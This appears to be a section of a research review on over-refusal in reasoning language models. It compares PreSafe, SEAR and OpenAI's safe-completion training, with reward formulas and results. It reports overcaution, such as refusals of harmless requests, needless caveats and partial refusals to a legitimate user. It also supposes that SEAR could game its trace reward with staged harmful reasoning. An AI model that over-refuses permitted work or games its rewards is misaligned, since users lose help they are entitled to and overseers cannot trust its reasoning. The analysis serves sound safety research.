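Reasoning about rules can reduce over-refusal only if it can change the model's decision. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that the reasoning trace is frequently a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and scored the traces and answers with an automatic moderation tool. Most traces stayed safe throughout, but when a trace became harmful, the answer tended to as well. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models either avoid dangerous interpretations or follow them without recovering.

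The test is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because all the prompts were harmful. A model that immediately recognises a plainly harmful request has no need to explore it. To show that a model's reasoning about ambiguous requests merely justifies a refusal it has already decided on, researchers would need to show that it still refuses after identifying an innocent reading in its trace.

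Other evidence suggests that models can judge a request before they reason about it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that small DeepSeek models handled harmful prompts much more safely with their reasoning traces switched off, so in these models the trace often weakened a sound first judgement. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

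But reasoning can also change a model's initial judgement of a request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied harmful aims that become clear only when a model combines information from different parts of a long text. More reasoning led to more refusals, partly because the models seemed to recognise the harmful intent better. In the AdvChain study, models started out helpful on harmless requests but reasoned their way to a refusal over many steps. The decision whether to refuse can evidently come before the trace, during it, or more than once, depending on the model and the request.

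### Deciding before the trace begins

Chen and colleagues' remedy, PreSafe, trains the model to judge a request before it writes anything. They collect the decisions of a safer model, such as a reasoning model with its trace switched off, and use them to train a small classifier that predicts how likely that model is to refuse a given request. They then attach a temporary component to the reasoning model that must predict the same probability from the model's activations, averaged over the whole prompt. They use the errors in that prediction to update the reasoning model's own parameters. The model also learns from examples to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about harmless ones. The training uses no reinforcement learning, and they remove the temporary component afterward.

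On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that break common policies, the share that DeepSeek-R1-7B failed to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4%. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 26.0% to 2.9%.

An early decision could reduce over-refusal by stopping a passing doubt before it grows, as doubts did in the AdvChain traces. But it could also increase over-refusal, because the classifier learns whether the teacher refuses a request, not whether the request is harmful. If the teacher refuses a request to kill a Python process, the student learns to refuse it too, and without a reasoning trace it has no chance to correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues report reasoning performance comparable to that of the original models on mathematics and science questions, but few such questions sound dangerous, so the result provides little evidence about borderline requests.

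### Rewarding the trace for exploring

Kim and Kumar want the opposite of an early decision. Their model, SEAR, learns to think through the harmful reading of a prompt and then return to a safe answer. They start from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has already learned by imitation to reason about safety, and continue with reinforcement learning. On a harmful prompt, the total reward is

min(harmfulness of the trace, 0.3) + (1 − harmfulness of the answer)

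On a harmless prompt, the reward is the answer's helpfulness. Because of the 0.3 cap, making the trace more harmful beyond that point does not increase the reward.

Training failed when the whole response received this total as a single score. Traces grew more harmful than the task required, including on ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. Sharing credit between the trace and the answer probably contributed. Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt all end in a perfectly safe answer, but the harmfulness scores of their traces are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Under GRPO, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training makes two of the answers less likely and two more likely, although all four are equally safe. SEAR therefore scores the trace and the answer separately, crediting the trace's tokens for exploration and the answer's tokens for safety.

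Kim and Kumar report that SEAR had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of similar type and size. It did better than TARS, an earlier model also trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety, and roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter version of TARS. This supports the idea that exploring a request can help a model tell real danger from apparent danger. However, SEAR received extra reinforcement learning as well as a new reward, and the result comes from one small model.

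SEAR also gives up the protection that OpenAI gets by hiding the trace. Because the reward depends on the trace, the model might learn a new way to rubber-stamp its decisions, by writing a few harmful-looking sentences before a decision it has already made. Training on harmless prompts at the same time should discourage this, since irrelevant harmful reasoning could spoil those answers, but it does not rule it out.

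### From judging the request to judging the answer

OpenAI later identified a weakness in how o3 used its rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answers it in full. The other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refuses. In the published excerpts, only the reasoning trace for the second request mentions a policy. The wording seems to have determined whether o3 consulted its rules, so it could refuse a user with a good reason and give the details to one with a bad reason.

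Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is to train for safe completions. A safe completion gives as much help as the rules allow. The training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what the model learns in each. In the imitation stage, traces choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety s from 0 to 1. Both see only the prompt and the final answer. The reward is

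h × s

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests with useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The table applies the formula to an invented request that the model can't fully answer without breaking the rules.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High-level answer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
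| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

For a harmless request, a full answer would score 1.00, while a bare refusal would still score only 0.05. The formula therefore penalises over-refusal heavily without a separate term for it.

It also changes the refusal threshold. In the earlier calculations, a large penalty for harmful answers favored refusing even at a small risk. Here the worst possible answer scores 0, hardly less than a bare refusal, so the model's caution depends on how well the safe alternatives score. Suppose a full answer scores 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, and a high-level answer always scores 0.6. The full answer then has the higher expected reward when the chance of a violation is below 40%. If the high-level answer scored 0.95 for helpfulness instead, the model would hold back details at any risk above 5%. It could then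 become overcautious again, giving vague answers to harmless questions.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. It had previously instructed the model to refuse requests that resembled a search for illegal advice. The model is now supposed to consider whether its answer would make harmful action materially easier, so it can describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. It should still decline when a user states a clear intent to cause harm.

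### Fewer bare refusals, and perhaps more caveats

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. They trained and compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. A model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

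In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same on clearly harmless or malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and unclear prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The patterns for o3 and GPT-5 were similar, but those models differ in many other ways.

Much of the large gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, a response that offers only safety information gets 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives can get 3. A model can gain two points by refusing more constructively, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant to over-refusal, though an average rating doesn't show how many needless refusals the training removed.

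Safe completions can also give legitimate users less help. GPT-5 declined to give firework details that o3 had supplied for the same engineering-style request. It apologised, advised the user to follow fire regulations and work under a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered a checklist and a circuit template without numbers. This is a partial refusal under XSTest's categories. For a professional preparing a display, it is less useful than o3's answer, even if the risk of misuse justifies the extra caution.

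The example also shows how partial answers could lead to more caveats. A model that leaves something out has to explain the gap, and the reward counts safety advice and referrals as help. Some caveats are useful, since a reader should know that an answer is incomplete. The helpfulness and safety ratings do not count caveats separately, so they cannot show whether needless caveats became more common.

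The formula itself gives little incentive to add caveats to harmless answers. If an answer already has a safety score of 1, a warning cannot raise the score and can only make the answer less helpful. But when the safety scorer's uncertainty puts the score below 1, a warning can increase the reward. If it lifts the safety score from 0.90 to 0.95, as in the earlier example, the reward rises unless helpfulness falls by more than about 5%. Whether safe-completion training makes disclaimers more common therefore depends largely on how often the safety scorer rates harmless answers as borderline, and on whether the helpfulness scorer gives lower scores to answers with needless warnings.
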